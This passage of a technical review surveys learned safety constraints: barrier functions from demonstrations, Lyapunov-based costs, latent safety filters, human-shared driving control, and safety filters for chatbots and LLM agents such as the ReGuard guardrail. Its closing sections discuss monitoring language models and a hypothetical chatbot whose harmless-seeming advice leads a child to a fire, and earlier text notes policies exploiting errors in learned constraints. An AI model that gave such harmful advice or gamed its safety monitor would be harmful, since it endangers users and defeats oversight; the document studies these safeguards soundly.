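The method needs recordings of the expert's states, but no recorded actions or human labels. It treats the expert's states as safe and the learner's as unsafe. The second assumption becomes less accurate as the learner improves, because a good imitator spends most of its time in safe states. Vishwakarma and colleagues acknowledge that the result can be overcautious when the demonstrations cover only a few of the acceptable ways to do a task.

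They added the barrier to three existing methods. GAIL and AIRL train a policy and then discard the discriminator, whereas MPAIL keeps the learned score and uses it to plan while the robot runs. In simulation, they tested a small car in a maze with a wall that was absent during training. On a real car, they ran GAIL and MPAIL five times in each of four obstacle layouts.

| Method | Collisions in simulation | Collisions on the real car | Real car reached the goal |
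|---|---|---|---|
| GAIL | 20.5% | 10 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| AIRL | 0% | – | – |
| AIRL with barrier | 0% | – | – |
| MPAIL | 12.3% | 6 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| MPAIL with barrier | 0% | 0 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

For AIRL, the barrier made no difference to collisions in the test, and plain AIRL had higher reward and fewer violations during training. For GAIL, the barrier stopped the collisions on the real car, but the car almost never reached its destination. Only the planner, which still uses the barrier at every step, was both safe and useful on the real car. These results support using the barrier as a learned score more strongly than building it into a policy and then discarding it.

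Nobody wrote a safety rule for the discriminator, but its input was only three numbers: the car's two position coordinates and whether there was an obstacle at that position. The third number defines a collision, and engineers had chosen it in advance. A camera image of a bag contains no such number for "about to spill", so the experiment doesn't show that the method could learn that property.

### Designing costs with Lyapunov functions

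The fifth chapter of the dissertation by Castaneda Garcia-Rozas uses a Lyapunov function, which measures progress towards a target. Reinforcement learning usually minimises a sum of future costs, in which each further step counts for less by a discount factor γ. If the cost is just the distance from a target, γ has to be close to 1 for the policy to become stable, and problems with such long horizons need a lot of data. The chapter adds the change in a rough Lyapunov function W to the ordinary cost ℓ of each step:

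ℓ(x, u) + W(x′) − W(x).

When the discount factor γ is 0, the learner looks only for an action that lowers W at low cost in the present step. When γ is 1, the changes in W add up to its final value minus its starting value. This total is the same for every policy that reaches the target, so W no longer affects which policy is best. γ therefore controls how much experience can correct for a faulty W.

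For example, a pendulum's motor may be too weak to lift it directly. Suppose that pushing upwards lowers W from 4 to 3 and then to 2.5, where the pendulum gets stuck. Swinging backwards first raises W to 5, but the return swing lowers W to 1. If we leave out ℓ, the two-step costs are −1 − 0.5γ for pushing and 1 − 4γ for swinging, so swinging is better only if γ is above about 0.57.

For a simulated pendulum with a strong motor, for example, adding W cut the training needed for a stable policy from 92 rounds to 5. With a weak motor, W was a poor guide. Adding it still cut training from 389 rounds to 198, but required a larger γ.

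The method also worked on real machines. A four-legged robot followed commanded speeds more accurately after training on five minutes of data, with γ = 0 and a W derived from a simplified model. When it carried an unexpected load of about a third of its own mass, training on one minute of data cut its tracking error by about two thirds. In another test, a motorised cart had to swing a pendulum upright and balance it, using a value function learned in simulation as W. The cart succeeded after one ten-second trial, and after a second trial it could recover from pushes.

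In a simulated version of the cart test, the method still worked with the learned W after the cart's mass and friction were tripled, but it failed when the pendulum's length and mass were halved.

In all these tasks, engineers could write down the target, such as a speed, a gait or an upright pendulum. The results show that a control-theoretic function can make training faster, but not that it can convey an unwritten preference.

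### Switching and smooth correction

The latent safety filter in the Skittles experiment switches between the original policy and a safety policy, which picks whatever action keeps the robot furthest from failure. If the robot is holding the bag badly, the safest choice may be never to lift it. If the original policy keeps trying to lift it, the robot can get stuck switching between the two policies.

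A smooth filter instead looks for the acceptable action closest to the policy's own. In *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, Nakamura and colleagues write this as

minimise ‖a − a_policy‖ subject to Q(z, a) − ε ≥ α(Q(z, a_safe) − ε).

Here Q is a critic that estimates the safety value after taking action a in latent state z, and a_safe is the safety policy's action. The number ε allows for errors, and α is the share of the remaining safety that one step must preserve. Filters that preserve a human driver's control use the same form.

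Suppose the safest action has Q = 0.45, ε is 0.05 and α is 0.85. An action then needs a Q of at least 0.39 to pass the smooth filter. If the policy proposes an action with Q = 0.2, a switching filter allows it because 0.2 is above ε. The smooth filter intervenes, but because it does so earlier, it might only need to slow the lift slightly.

This works only if Q distinguishes between slightly safer and slightly riskier actions. Nakamura and colleagues identify two reasons why ordinary latent value functions do not.

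The first reason is that the classifier used as the margin function is trained only on "safe" and "failed" labels, so its output tends to be nearly constant on each side of the boundary and to jump suddenly between them. The value function inherits this shape. If every available action scores about 0.95 until just before a spill, the filter has no basis for ranking them until it is nearly too late to prevent the spill.

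Nakamura and colleagues prove a bound on how steep V can be:

L_V ≤ L_ℓ · max{1, (1 − γ)/(1 − γL_f)}.

L_V and L_ℓ are the maximum rates of change of V and the margin, and L_f is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two states. The bound requires γL_f to be below 1. With γ = 0.995, the value Nakamura and colleagues use in training, the distance between nearby states can grow by only about 0.5% per step. A gripper touching a bag could easily break that condition, and they acknowledge that contact weakens the bound and that learned latent spaces may not satisfy its assumptions. The bound shows that a smooth margin is enough for a smooth V, but the evidence that a steep margin makes V steep comes only from their experiments.

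The second reason is that the critic trains mostly on the safety policy's actions. If the safety policy never grasps the bag, the critic gets little training data on what happens when a robot grasps or drags it. But those are the actions the critic has to evaluate when the filter is in use.

### Repairing the value function

Nakamura and colleagues add a gradient penalty to smooth the margin. They choose a random point on the straight line between a safe latent state and a failed one, and penalise the margin if its slope there differs from a small target. Another term raises the average score of safe states relative to failed ones, and the original labels still determine whether each state's score should be above or below zero.

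This requires no extra labelling, but people never say how close a bag is to spilling. They supply only the sign of the margin, and the penalty scales its size according to distance in the latent space. The labels don't ensure that a state with half the margin looks twice as risky to a person.

To give the critic relevant experience, they start half of the imagined rollouts with the original policy's actions and use the safety policy for the rest. This makes the filter less independent of the policy it corrects. A builder might have to retrain the critic to use the filter with a very different policy, although the labels could stay the same. Seo and colleagues found that their plain filter raised the failure rate of a policy whose behaviour the recordings did not cover.

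The first test used a simulated car and two round obstacles. Without the filter, the policy avoided a collision in 41 of 100 runs. The smoother margin reduced the largest one-step jump from 1.2 to 0.17 without making the classifier less accurate. The table gives the average size of the filter's changes to the steering, followed by the percentage of runs without a collision.

| Margin function | Switching filter | Smooth filter |
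|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 1.5 / 97% | 1.3 / 97% |
| With gradient penalty | 2.0 / 100% | 1.1 / 100% |

Nakamura and colleagues report that corrections became 45% smaller, falling from 2.0 to 1.1. But the 2.0 comes from a switching filter with the new margin, which made larger corrections than the ordinary switching filter. Compared with the ordinary filter, the reduction is about 27%.

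The robot-arm experiment is stronger evidence, and it involves a property that people could label but not write down. The policy had learned from 215 demonstrations, some with safe grasps and some with grasps that led to spills. Each filter was tested in 20 trials from each of three starting positions.

| Filter | Spilled | Did not lift the bag | Lifted it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62% | 0% | 38% |
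| Switching | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth, ordinary margin | 0% | 62% | 38% |
| Smooth, with both remedies | 0% | 20% | 80% |

The switching filter prevented every spill, but the arm usually stalled instead, so the success rate did not rise. The smooth filter with both remedies often guided the arm to a better grasp, which doubled the success rate. From the starting position where the unfiltered policy always spilled, the smooth filter succeeded in all 20 trials and the switching filter in two. From the starting position where the policy's choice of grasp varied, the smooth filter succeeded in 40% of trials and stalled in 60%. Nakamura and colleagues explain that the filter sometimes pushed the arm into situations the policy had not learned to handle. A policy trained under the constraint could learn to handle such situations during training.

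Smooth filtering also requires more computation. These dynamics are not control-affine, so the filter can't use the fast quadratic program of the in-distribution barrier. Instead, it tries 7,600 candidate actions, just under half of them blends of the two policies' actions, and falls back on the safety policy if none passes. It relies on the critic's direct estimate of each action, which takes about 10 milliseconds for all the candidates. Predicting each outcome with the world model took 115 milliseconds for only 30 candidates, and the computer ran out of memory at 50.

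### Exploiting errors in a learned constraint

Training a policy against a learned constraint rewards any behavior the constraint scores well, including behavior it scores well by mistake. If a critic wrongly gives a tilted bag a high score, its gradients will push the actor towards tilting the bag. Researchers could test this directly by freezing a learned constraint, training a policy against it, and checking whether real failures rise while predicted ones fall. The experiments above provide only indirect evidence.

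In the maze experiment, the rate of actual violations fell during training for the methods that used a barrier. We would expect the opposite if the learners were exploiting the barrier's errors. But the discriminator kept training on the learner's behaviour, so training could correct its mistakes once the learner began to benefit from them. BarrierFormer's critic likewise received new collision labels from the simulator. BarrierFormer's violation penalty trains both the critic and the actor, so training can reduce the penalty by changing the critic's scores for states instead of improving the actor's choices, although the collision labels limit this effect.

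The closest measurement comes from a version of the filter that Nakamura and colleagues trained without the original policy's actions and used to correct a fixed, unsafe lift of the bag. The arm moved erratically and spilled sweets in 20% of trials, more often than with the mixed training. Searching thousands of actions for one that an inaccurate critic accepts creates the same risk as training against that critic, because the critic can accept an action by mistake.

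Adding the policy's actions to the critic's training reduced this problem without new labels, because the world model and the existing classifier could score the outcomes. That would not help if the classifier misclassified some spills as safe. The critic would learn the same error for more actions, and someone would have to look at new images to correct it.

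## Applying the method where people share the control or the road

Unlike a wall, a person reacts to an approaching car. When she is driving another car, a robot can't overrule her. Its safety then depends on what she does next, so her reactions become part of the dynamics. When she is steering the robot itself, a filter can overrule her, as the latent safety filter did when an operator using a headset jerked the bag of sweets upwards. It then matters how much correction she will accept. In either case, the property that is hard to specify may be her own sense of safety, which she can report but an engineer can't determine from the positions and speeds of the cars.

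### Predicting the other driver

Suppose a robot car is waiting at a junction and needs 3 seconds to cross. A human driver is approaching on the other road at 15 m/s. If she accelerates at a m/s², she travels 45 + 4.5a metres in that time, so the robot can go only if she is farther away than that. The required gap depends on what the robot assumes about a:

| Model of the driver | Assumption | Gap needed |
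|---|---|---|
| Worst case | She may accelerate at 3 m/s², the most her car can do | 58.5 m |
| Constant speed | She neither accelerates nor brakes | 45 m |
| Backup action | If necessary, she brakes at 2 m/s² or harder | 36 m |
| Limits from data | She accelerates at no more than 0.5 m/s², the most that recorded drivers did near an occupied junction | 47.3 m |
| Confidence-aware prediction | As in the recordings while she drives as predicted, otherwise the worst case | 47.3 to 58.5 m |

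The worst-case model gives the strongest guarantee, because a robot that can avoid a driver who is trying to hit it can avoid anyone. But it can leave the robot unable to move. On a two-lane road, an oncoming driver could always swerve across the centre line too late for anyone to respond, so a robot that guards against this can never drive there. Leung, Veer and colleagues (2022) computed the unsafe set under this model in *Learning Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts from Demonstrations* and found that it included ordinary situations, such as driving beside a car in the next lane.

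Confidence-aware methods, as Leung and colleagues describe them, relax the worst-case assumption while a person's observed behavior matches the model's predictions, and restore it when the two differ. This makes safety depend on the quality of the prediction model. The adjustment can also come too late. If the driver speeds up when the robot is halfway across the junction, the robot has already accepted the smaller gap.

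Inala, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Human-Interactive Control via Shielding*, assume less about ordinary behaviour. The other driver may do anything until she can no longer be sure of avoiding a collision. She then takes one of a set of backup actions, such as braking at some minimum rate while steering within a limited range. They also assume that she allows for the possibility that the robot will brake. Before each action, the robot runs a check:

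1. It assumes that it will take the proposed action for one step and then brake until it stops.
2. It computes a set that contains every state the two cars could reach if the driver uses any combination of her backup actions.
3. It accepts the action if this set contains no collisions and both cars end up at rest. Otherwise it brakes.

When the gap at the junction is 40 m, the robot that plans for the worst case waits, while the robot with a backup model goes because the driver can avoid a collision by braking at just over 1 m/s². The designer has to choose backup actions that suit the place. In one further simulation, the robot pulled over to the hard shoulder of a motorway, and in another it cleared a junction before stopping.

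Inala and colleagues proved that the robot never collides with anyone who meets the assumptions if it starts from a safe standstill. The researchers supplied the backup actions and defined failure as a collision, so no part of the constraint was learned. They tested the check on a policy that drove straight for its goal and ignored other people. In simulated merges, crossings and left turns, the checked policy never collided and was much faster than a conventional planner that assumed people would keep a constant speed.

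Eighteen people then drove the other car with a keyboard. The researchers told them to put safety first but try to reach their goal before the robot. This time the conventional planner was somewhat safer than the checked policy, though still slower. Some of the checked runs must therefore have ended in collisions, and if the proof is correct, the people in those runs did not behave as the model assumed. Inala and colleagues had tuned the assumed actions on simulated drivers to make the robot as aggressive as possible without a simulated collision. They suggest more conservative settings, tuned to data from human drivers.

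### Inferring limits from driving data

Leung and colleagues infer these limits from recordings. They assume that safe, reasonable drivers do not get into situations where a collision is unavoidable. If so, every recorded state lies inside a control-invariant set, meaning a set of states that the car can stay within forever if it takes the right actions. The task is to find such a set, and the actions it permits, from examples of people staying inside it.

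Engineers still define the failure set. For two cars on a motorway, it contains every state in which one car's position relative to the other falls inside an ellipse 10.8 m long and 4.8 m wide. The function h is negative inside this set. The recordings show how quickly people allow themselves to approach h = 0.

For the car heading for a wall, h is just the distance d. As in the first example of a barrier penalty, dh/dt is then −v whatever the driver does. A high-order barrier function gets round this by applying the barrier condition twice:

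ψ₁ = dh/dt + α₁(h) ≥ 0
ψ₂ = dψ₁/dt + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0.

The functions α₁ and α₂ are strictly increasing and zero at zero, like γ in the ordinary barrier condition. The first line limits speed, and the second limits the driver's actions. If h and ψ₁ start non-negative and every action satisfies the second line, both stay non-negative.

The simplest choice is α₁(h) = p₁h and α₂(ψ₁) = p₂ψ₁. For a car that brakes at rate b, the two conditions become

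ψ₁ = p₁d − v ≥ 0
ψ₂ = b − p₁v + p₂(p₁d − v) ≥ 0.

The first means the driver never goes faster than p₁ metres per second for each metre of distance left. Rearranging the second gives the gentlest permitted braking, (p₁ + p₂)v − p₁p₂d. If p₁ and p₂ are both 0.5, a driver at 10 m/s can coast until she is 40 m from the wall. If she is still going 10 m/s, she must brake at 2.5 m/s² when she is 30 m away and at 5 m/s² when she is 20 m away. If both are 1, she can coast until she is 20 m away, so larger values of p₁ and p₂ describe bolder driving.

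Training looks for the values that best fit the recordings. Very large values would permit everything in the data, so the loss also has to penalise rules that are too loose. With the weights that Leung and colleagues used in their first experiment, it is the average over recorded states and actions of

[−ψ₂]⁺ + [−ψ₁]⁺ + 0.001 × ([tanh ψ₂]⁺ + [tanh ψ₁]⁺ + p₁² + p₂²).

The first two terms penalise rules that the recorded driver broke, and the others penalise rules that she satisfied with a margin. Because tanh levels off at 1, a car that is far from the obstacle and driving away can't dominate the result.

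For example, suppose a driver 30 m from the wall at 10 m/s brakes at 3 m/s²:

| p₁ = p₂ | ψ₁ | ψ₂ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | −0.2 | 0.201 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 20 | 13 | 0.004 |

The first rule forbids what she did and the third permits much more than she did, so training prefers the second.

Leung and colleagues first tried this on simulated paths around a circular obstacle, generated from a known rule. Three of the four function shapes they tried for α₁ and α₂ closely recovered the original behaviour. They then used recordings of drivers weaving through motorway traffic. With two cars, the condition also depends on the other driver's action, which the robot usually can't observe, so they trained a model to predict a range for that action and assumed the worst action within it. Straight-line functions worked best, so the learned part of the constraint consisted of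 two numbers, p₁ and p₂.

A rule fitted this way is not necessarily a valid barrier function. When ψ₁ is zero, the second condition requires braking at p₁v or harder. With p₁ = 1, that means at least 10 m/s² at a speed of 10 m/s, but the car in the running example can brake at no more than 6 m/s². The loss does not check whether the required braking is possible outside the recorded states.

### From the limits to a safety value function

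Leung and colleagues use the learned condition to limit the other driver's actions when computing the safety value function V, rather than as a filter. In their calculation, she can choose only actions compatible with the learned condition, instead of anything her car can physically do, as in the usual worst-case calculation.

Because the condition applies to both cars together, it leaves open which car is responsible for meeting it. If it requires two merging cars to slow down by a total of 4 m/s², whoever commits first can leave all the braking to the other. The robot commits first in the usual calculation, which would make the human responsible for keeping both cars safe. Leung and colleagues reverse the order. The human may choose any action that leaves the robot at least one permitted action, and the robot must make up the difference. They prove that this order is more cautious.

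They compared the result with the worst case, and with two simpler models in which both cars brake fully or keep a constant velocity. The calculation looked two seconds ahead. The entries are percentages of all the states on a grid:

| Model | Unsafe here and in the worst case | Unsafe only in the worst case | Unsafe only here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits from data | 9.62 | 1.30 | 0.15 |
| Both cars brake | 9.40 | 1.52 | 2.52 |
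| Both keep their velocity | 9.43 | 1.49 | 2.79 |

The simpler models also assume fixed behavior for the robot, so it never swerves, and they mark some states as unsafe from which it could escape even a worst-case driver. The learned limits largely avoid that mistake and reclassify about 12% of the worst-case unsafe set as safe. The unsafe region becomes narrower, which fits the expectation that drivers in the next lane will stay there. The benefit could be larger in practice, since the grid includes cars pointing up to 72° away from the direction of the road.

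The evidence from real traffic is weaker. Leung and colleagues computed V for recordings from a Los Angeles motorway that contained no collisions, so an ideal model would mark every state as safe. Learning the limits made almost no difference for the closest encounters. The lowest value was −0.38 in the worst-case model and −0.37 with the learned limits, and the 5th percentiles were 0.24 and 0.23. Only the model in which both cars brake marked every recorded state as safe, and Leung and colleagues consider it too optimistic. They did not test a car that used any of these models to drive.

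### When the data mislead

A recording without a collision does not prove that the driver could have avoided one throughout. At 30 m/s, a driver half a second behind another car has a gap of 15 m. If she takes one second to react and both cars then brake equally hard, she needs 30 m. She avoided a collision only because the car in front never braked hard, but the method treats her behaviour as evidence of a control-invariant set.

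A few such drivers can have a large effect on the fit, because the loss above penalizes breaking a rule far more than leaving room to spare. Loosening the rule by moving p₁ and p₂ from 0.5 to 1 adds at most 0.0035 to the average loss, so the looser rule would fit better if one driver in a hundred broke the stricter one by more than 0.35 m/s².

In a model of other people, a rule that permits too much makes the robot more cautious, because it has to prepare for more of what they might do. The same rule would be dangerous as a guide to the robot's own driving. Recordings of unusually careful drivers, however, make the robot expect too much care from everyone else. Inala and colleagues raise this objection to learned models in general, noting that people may behave differently in a laboratory than on a street and that a model may not account for behaviour missing from its data.

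Leung and colleagues acknowledge that a driver who breaks the learned condition invalidates any assurance based on it. They suggest adding a separate detector for unfamiliar behaviour. Their method also considers cars in pairs, so it can miss cases where the robot could avoid either of two cars but not both.

The method also assumes that all drivers are avoiding the same obstacle and differ only in how they avoid it, an assumption that matters more for properties that are hard to specify. A driver who hangs back from lorries because spray frightens her would seem cautious about collisions. The fit might reproduce her distance from lorries, but it would be wrong about what she does on a dry day.

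### Filtering a person's own controls

A robot that shares the road with a person needs a model of her because it can't change what she does, whereas a filter on her own controls doesn't need one because it can correct any input she gives. Even a filter that prevents every accident could make her feel that she is no longer driving.

In *Safety with Agency*, Lidard and colleagues (2025) tested this with 83 people in a racing simulator. The participants drove a BMW around the Silverstone circuit and tried to overtake a slower Mazda. The researchers supplied the margin function, which is the distance to the edge of the track or to the other car, whichever is smaller. A neural network learned V by trial and error over three weeks and 12.8 million simulator steps, without any equations for the car.

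One group drove with a smooth filter and another with a switching filter, both based on the same learned values. The third group had no filter. Everyone drove for five minutes without help, ten minutes with their group's filter (or none), and another five without help. The researchers told all participants that they might receive help in the middle session, so that the unfiltered group would reveal any placebo effect.

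The questionnaires after each session asked, for example, whether the participants felt in control throughout the race and whether the drive felt jerky. For the middle session, the results were:

| Outcome | Smooth filter compared with no filter | Smooth filter compared with switching filter |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per minute | Significantly fewer | No significant difference |
| Collisions | No significant difference | No significant difference |
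| Feeling of control | No significant difference | Significantly stronger |
| Feeling of smoothness | No significant difference | Significantly better |
| Satisfaction | Significantly higher | Significantly higher |

The reduction in failures came from keeping people on the track. The effect on collisions was unclear, partly because the researchers did not train V against a worst-case opponent. Such an opponent could swerve into any car beside it, so a filter that guarded against this would have made overtaking impossible.

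The smooth filter intervened during 30.3% of the driving time, compared with 19.7% for the switching filter. But it made smaller changes, averaging 0.184 compared with 0.305, where steering, throttle and brake each range from −1 to 1. If those averages are per intervention, the two filters changed the drivers' inputs by nearly the same total amount. People seem to have objected more to abrupt corrections than to frequent ones.

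The evidence from Oh and colleagues is too weak to support their conclusion that the smooth filter does not compromise people's sense of control. The unfiltered group gave the highest average ratings for both control and smoothness. With 25 people in that group and 29 in each of the others, the study could have missed a moderate loss. The comparison between the smooth and switching filters is more convincing. Participants sat in a stationary rig, so they could not feel the jolts that would make a real car uncomfortable. Oh and colleagues warn that drivers could come to rely on the filter and learn less as a result.

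Broad, Murphey and Argall had asked earlier, in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control*, whether such help lets people do things they otherwise couldn't. Twenty participants flew a simulated lunar lander, which is hard to control because it becomes unstable as it tilts. They had to cross a line in three settings: open space, a space with moving obstacles and one with a narrow passage. Each person made ten attempts per setting with assistance and ten without. Half of the participants started with assistance.

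The assistance had no information about where the person wanted to go. Its controller used a learned model of the lander's motion and a hand-written cost function that penalised tilting, speed and closeness to obstacles. When the lander came within a set distance of an obstacle, the controller took over. Elsewhere, it accepted or blocked the person's command, depending on how well the command agreed with its own.

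People completed the task significantly more often with assistance, and the results suggest that it also improved their skill and their understanding of the lander. Assistance therefore made it possible to collect demonstrations that people might not have been able to give on their own, and a neural network could then learn to imitate the successful flights. Broad and colleagues ran this network with the same assistance, which helped keep it in situations like those in its training data.

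This design could frustrate a skilled pilot, though. The controller hovers when left alone, so it may block a command to move the lander quickly through empty space. The main findings cover success and skill, not whether people felt in control.

### Learning what a person regards as safe

A filter can prevent every collision and still frighten the passenger. The same mathematics can model her fear. At 10 m/s, a car that can brake at 6 m/s² has to start braking 8.33 m from a wall to avoid hitting it. Suppose the passenger becomes uneasy when the car is still coasting at 12.5 m. She may believe the car can brake at only 4 m/s², in which case it would have to start braking at 12.5 m. Her unease would then match the unsafe set calculated with that lower braking limit.

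Another explanation is that she knows how good the brakes are but wants about 4 m to spare. Both explanations fit the first observation but differ at other speeds. At 15 m/s, she would become uneasy at 28 m under the first and at 23 m under the second, so one more observation could distinguish them. Reachability analysis then predicts her reactions at untested speeds, although the predictions will be wrong if something else is bothering her, such as engine noise.

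*Enhancing Safety in Learning from Demonstration Algorithms via Control Barrier Function Shielding* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents SECURE, a method that learns a barrier function from states that a person marks as safe or nearly dangerous, so nobody has to demonstrate an accident. The nearly dangerous states are supposed to surround the dangerous ones, so that a robot can't reach danger without passing through them. If someone marks a harmless distance as too close, the method still treats it as too close.

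Yang and colleagues use less of the mathematics during training than the three-term barrier loss does. They train the barrier only to separate the two sets of states, then apply the condition on its rate of decrease in the filter. The filter draws a batch of actions from the robot's policy, keeps those that meet the condition and tries their average. If too few actions pass, it searches more widely. In a simulated arena with 16 randomly moving cars, this two-stage method led to dangerous situations in 3.3% of runs, compared with 77.7% for training the barrier and policy together.

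In a test on a real robot arm cutting food with a knife, the researchers marked safe and unsafe positions for their own arms near the robot. Under two methods without a barrier, the robot made contact with the person's arm in all ten of their runs. With the barrier, it made no contact and completed nine of its ten runs.

They then ran a study with 12 participants, in which a robot served coffee while the person beside it reached for a book. In the first session, each participant guided the robot arm through the task five times. The researchers replayed the motion, paused it at four points, and asked the participant to show which arm positions and cup angles were safe or unsafe. This took less than an hour and produced 2,500 safe states and 2,500 unsafe states per person.

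In the second session, the robot used a policy trained on either the participant's own demonstrations or everyone's, and a barrier trained in one of the same two ways. Each participant tried every combination three times and rated it:

| Policy trained on | Barrier trained on | Task (out of 105) | Safety (out of 42) | Perceived safety (out of 42) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data | Own data | 73.3 | 31.3 | 33.2 |
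| Own data | Everyone's data | 77.1 | 33.3 | 35.4 |
| Everyone's data | Own data | 81.6 | 35.4 | 36.4 |
| Everyone's data | Everyone's data | 73.6 | 35.3 | 35.8 |

Yang and colleagues suggest that the third row may show the value of a personal barrier, and some comments support this. One participant said it was "exactly how I defined my comfort zone". But none of the differences was statistically significant. When the policy came from the participant's own data, the shared barrier got higher ratings than the personal one. Averaged over both policies, the shared barrier also scored slightly higher on safety and perceived safety.

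Every combination included a barrier, so the ratings can't show whether people would have felt less safe without one. The knife test did compare results with and without a barrier, but it used the researchers' own labels and measured contact with an arm rather than how safe people felt.

Researchers have therefore measured whether people have fewer failures more thoroughly than whether a constraint matches a person's idea of safety:

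| Study | Learned or supplied constraint | Failures | Sense of control | Match with the person's idea of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inala and colleagues | Supplied | Measured with 18 people | Not measured | Assumed |
| Leung and colleagues | Failure set supplied, approach limits learned | Not measured in use | Not measured | Assumed from recorded driving |
| Broad and colleagues | Supplied | Task success measured with 20 people | Not a main finding | Assumed |
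| Oh and colleagues | Margin supplied, V learned | Measured with 83 people | Measured | Assumed, though people rated their confidence |
| Yang and colleagues, coffee study | Learned from people's labels | Rated by 12 people | Not measured | Rated by the same 12 |

Ratings measure that match only indirectly. A participant might rate the robot as safe because it moved slowly, even if its barrier was in the wrong place. A more direct test would be to hold back some of the states she had marked and count how many the barrier classifies as she did. Yang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a simulated robot whose correct barrier they knew, and the learned barrier agreed with the correct one on 98.1% of safe states and 95.9% of unsafe ones. A person's comfort has no known barrier to compare against, and she may change her mind once the robot starts to move.

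## Applying the method to chatbots and software agents

A chatbot's advice can lead to an accident several messages later. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a child who is home alone and wants to make popcorn. The chatbot tells her to pour the kernels into a bowl, cover it with a plate and put it in the microwave. When she asks how long to cook it, the chatbot suggests four minutes. Each message looks harmless, but if she uses a metal bowl, it could start a fire.

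Developers usually make chatbots safer by training them on examples or feedback from people, or by filtering out harmful text. Bajcsy and Fisac argue that a message's consequences depend on how the person responds and what the chatbot writes next, so no one can judge them from the message alone. They therefore treat the person and the chatbot as a single system that changes over time. They define safety as continuing to meet the person's critical needs, such as not being injured or financially ruined. These needs are constraints that must always hold, whereas ordinary preferences are part of the objective.

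The popcorn conversation has an unsafe set as well as a failure set. After telling the child to use "a bowl", the chatbot can still prevent a fire by asking what the bowl is made of. This is true even once the bowl is in the microwave, because she asks about the cooking time before starting it. Once she has that answer, she has no reason to write again until the popcorn is done. So if the bowl is metal, the reply "four minutes" makes the fire unavoidable, but a filter that reads only that reply has little reason to block it.

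### Translating the control terms

| Control term | Braking car | Chatbot | Where the translation is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | The person's situation, beliefs and intentions, which the chatbot estimates from the conversation | Two people can write the same messages in very different situations |
| Action | Braking or accelerating | Writing a word or message, or doing something online | The person decides what to do with the message |
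| Disturbance | A wet road | Whatever the person says or does next | Physics limits how slippery a road can be, but no known law limits how people react |
| Failure set | The car has hit the wall | The person has suffered serious harm | The chatbot may never find out |

Bajcsy and Fisac's safety value function assumes that the person gives the worst response within a range the designer chooses. If that range includes a child microwaving a metal bowl despite a clear warning, no answer from the chatbot is safe. A narrower range could exclude responses in which people knowingly harm themselves. Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to generate varied, plausible responses.

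They also prove that a system with a safety filter never enters the failure set if it starts in a state that the filter correctly classifies as safe, the person's behaviour stays within the assumed range, and the filter can predict whether its fallback policy will work. But the failure set consists of the states that the AI system itself classifies as failures. The guarantee could therefore hold for a chatbot that had no information about metal in microwaves, even if the user microwaved metal and the kitchen burned down.

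Someone therefore has to tell the system what counts as harm. Bajcsy and Fisac list four sources for this information: rules that apply to everyone; common sense extracted from a language model; explicit feedback from one person, such as a warning about an allergy; and inferences from that person's behaviour. They tested the second source informally by showing GPT-4 the popcorn conversation and asking whether the user might have been harmed. Its reply mentioned that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. This is encouraging, but the question itself prompted GPT-4 to look for harm, and Bajcsy and Fisac did not build or test a complete filter.

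### Training a language model to recover

A guardrail checks a language model's inputs or outputs while people are using it. Most guardrails block text that they classify as harmful, but refusing to act isn't always safe. For example, a model that is steering a car towards an obstacle needs to steer somewhere else. Pandya, Bland and colleagues, including Bajcsy and Fisac, trained a guardrail called ReGuard to replace dangerous actions with safer ones (*From Refusal to Recovery*, 2025). The paper appeared in the 2026 proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI.

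ReGuard is a fine-tuned version of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model from Meta. It receives a text description of the situation, including details such as the car's position and the distance and direction of each obstacle. The model turns this text into a latent state, which in the driving test is a sequence of 370 vectors of 1,024 numbers each. Unlike the latent safety filter for the bag of sweets, ReGuard doesn't need a learned world model, because a simulator provides the result of each action during training.

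A language model writes by scoring every token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one with a high score. Pandya and colleagues train each token's score to estimate the safety value after the model writes that token, using the same discounted recursion as latent safety filters. Since the margin changes only when an action is carried out, they apply the discount between actions, not between the tokens of one action.

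The same network therefore provides both a monitor and a recovery policy, so ReGuard can act as a switching filter for another model and write a replacement for any action it rejects. It needs only the other model's proposed actions, so it can protect a model whose weights or training data are unavailable.

Training a language model only for safety can make it produce gibberish. To avoid this, Pandya and colleagues let ReGuard choose only from the original model's most likely tokens, which together have 90% of the probability. They don't use the standard remedy, penalising departures from the original model's scores, because it would change the safety values, and their sign would no longer separate safe actions from unsafe ones. When ReGuard has to write whole sentences, they also combine its safety values with the original model's scores.

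None of the failures in Pandya and colleagues' experiments was hard to specify. In driving, the margin function was the distance to the nearest obstacle or road boundary, and in shopping it was the user's budget minus the total cost of the cart. The simulator could compute both. The experiments therefore test whether the recursion can find the unsafe set from a text description, but not whether it can extend human judgements that nobody can write down. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable information about outcomes, which many uses of AI agents don't have.

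### Driving, shopping and giving advice

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at a constant speed. Every half-second, the language model chose to steer left, right or straight ahead, aiming to pass two obstacles and reach the end of the track. Training ReGuard took 66 hours on one graphics processor.

Pandya and colleagues compared it with a controller that had access to the car's true state, and with five larger language models prompted to act as safety filters. They also trained two models on scores for individual actions. One received its scores from that controller, and the other from a language model that judged whether each action would keep the car safe.

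| System steering the car | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Controller with true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Trained on that controller's scores | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's scores | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| Three other language models | 22.3–23.4% | 70.2–76.8% |

ReGuard's performance came fairly close to that of the controller with perfect information. Its lead over the larger models is less impressive than it looks, because only ReGuard was trained in this simulator and GPT-5 had little opportunity to reason before answering.

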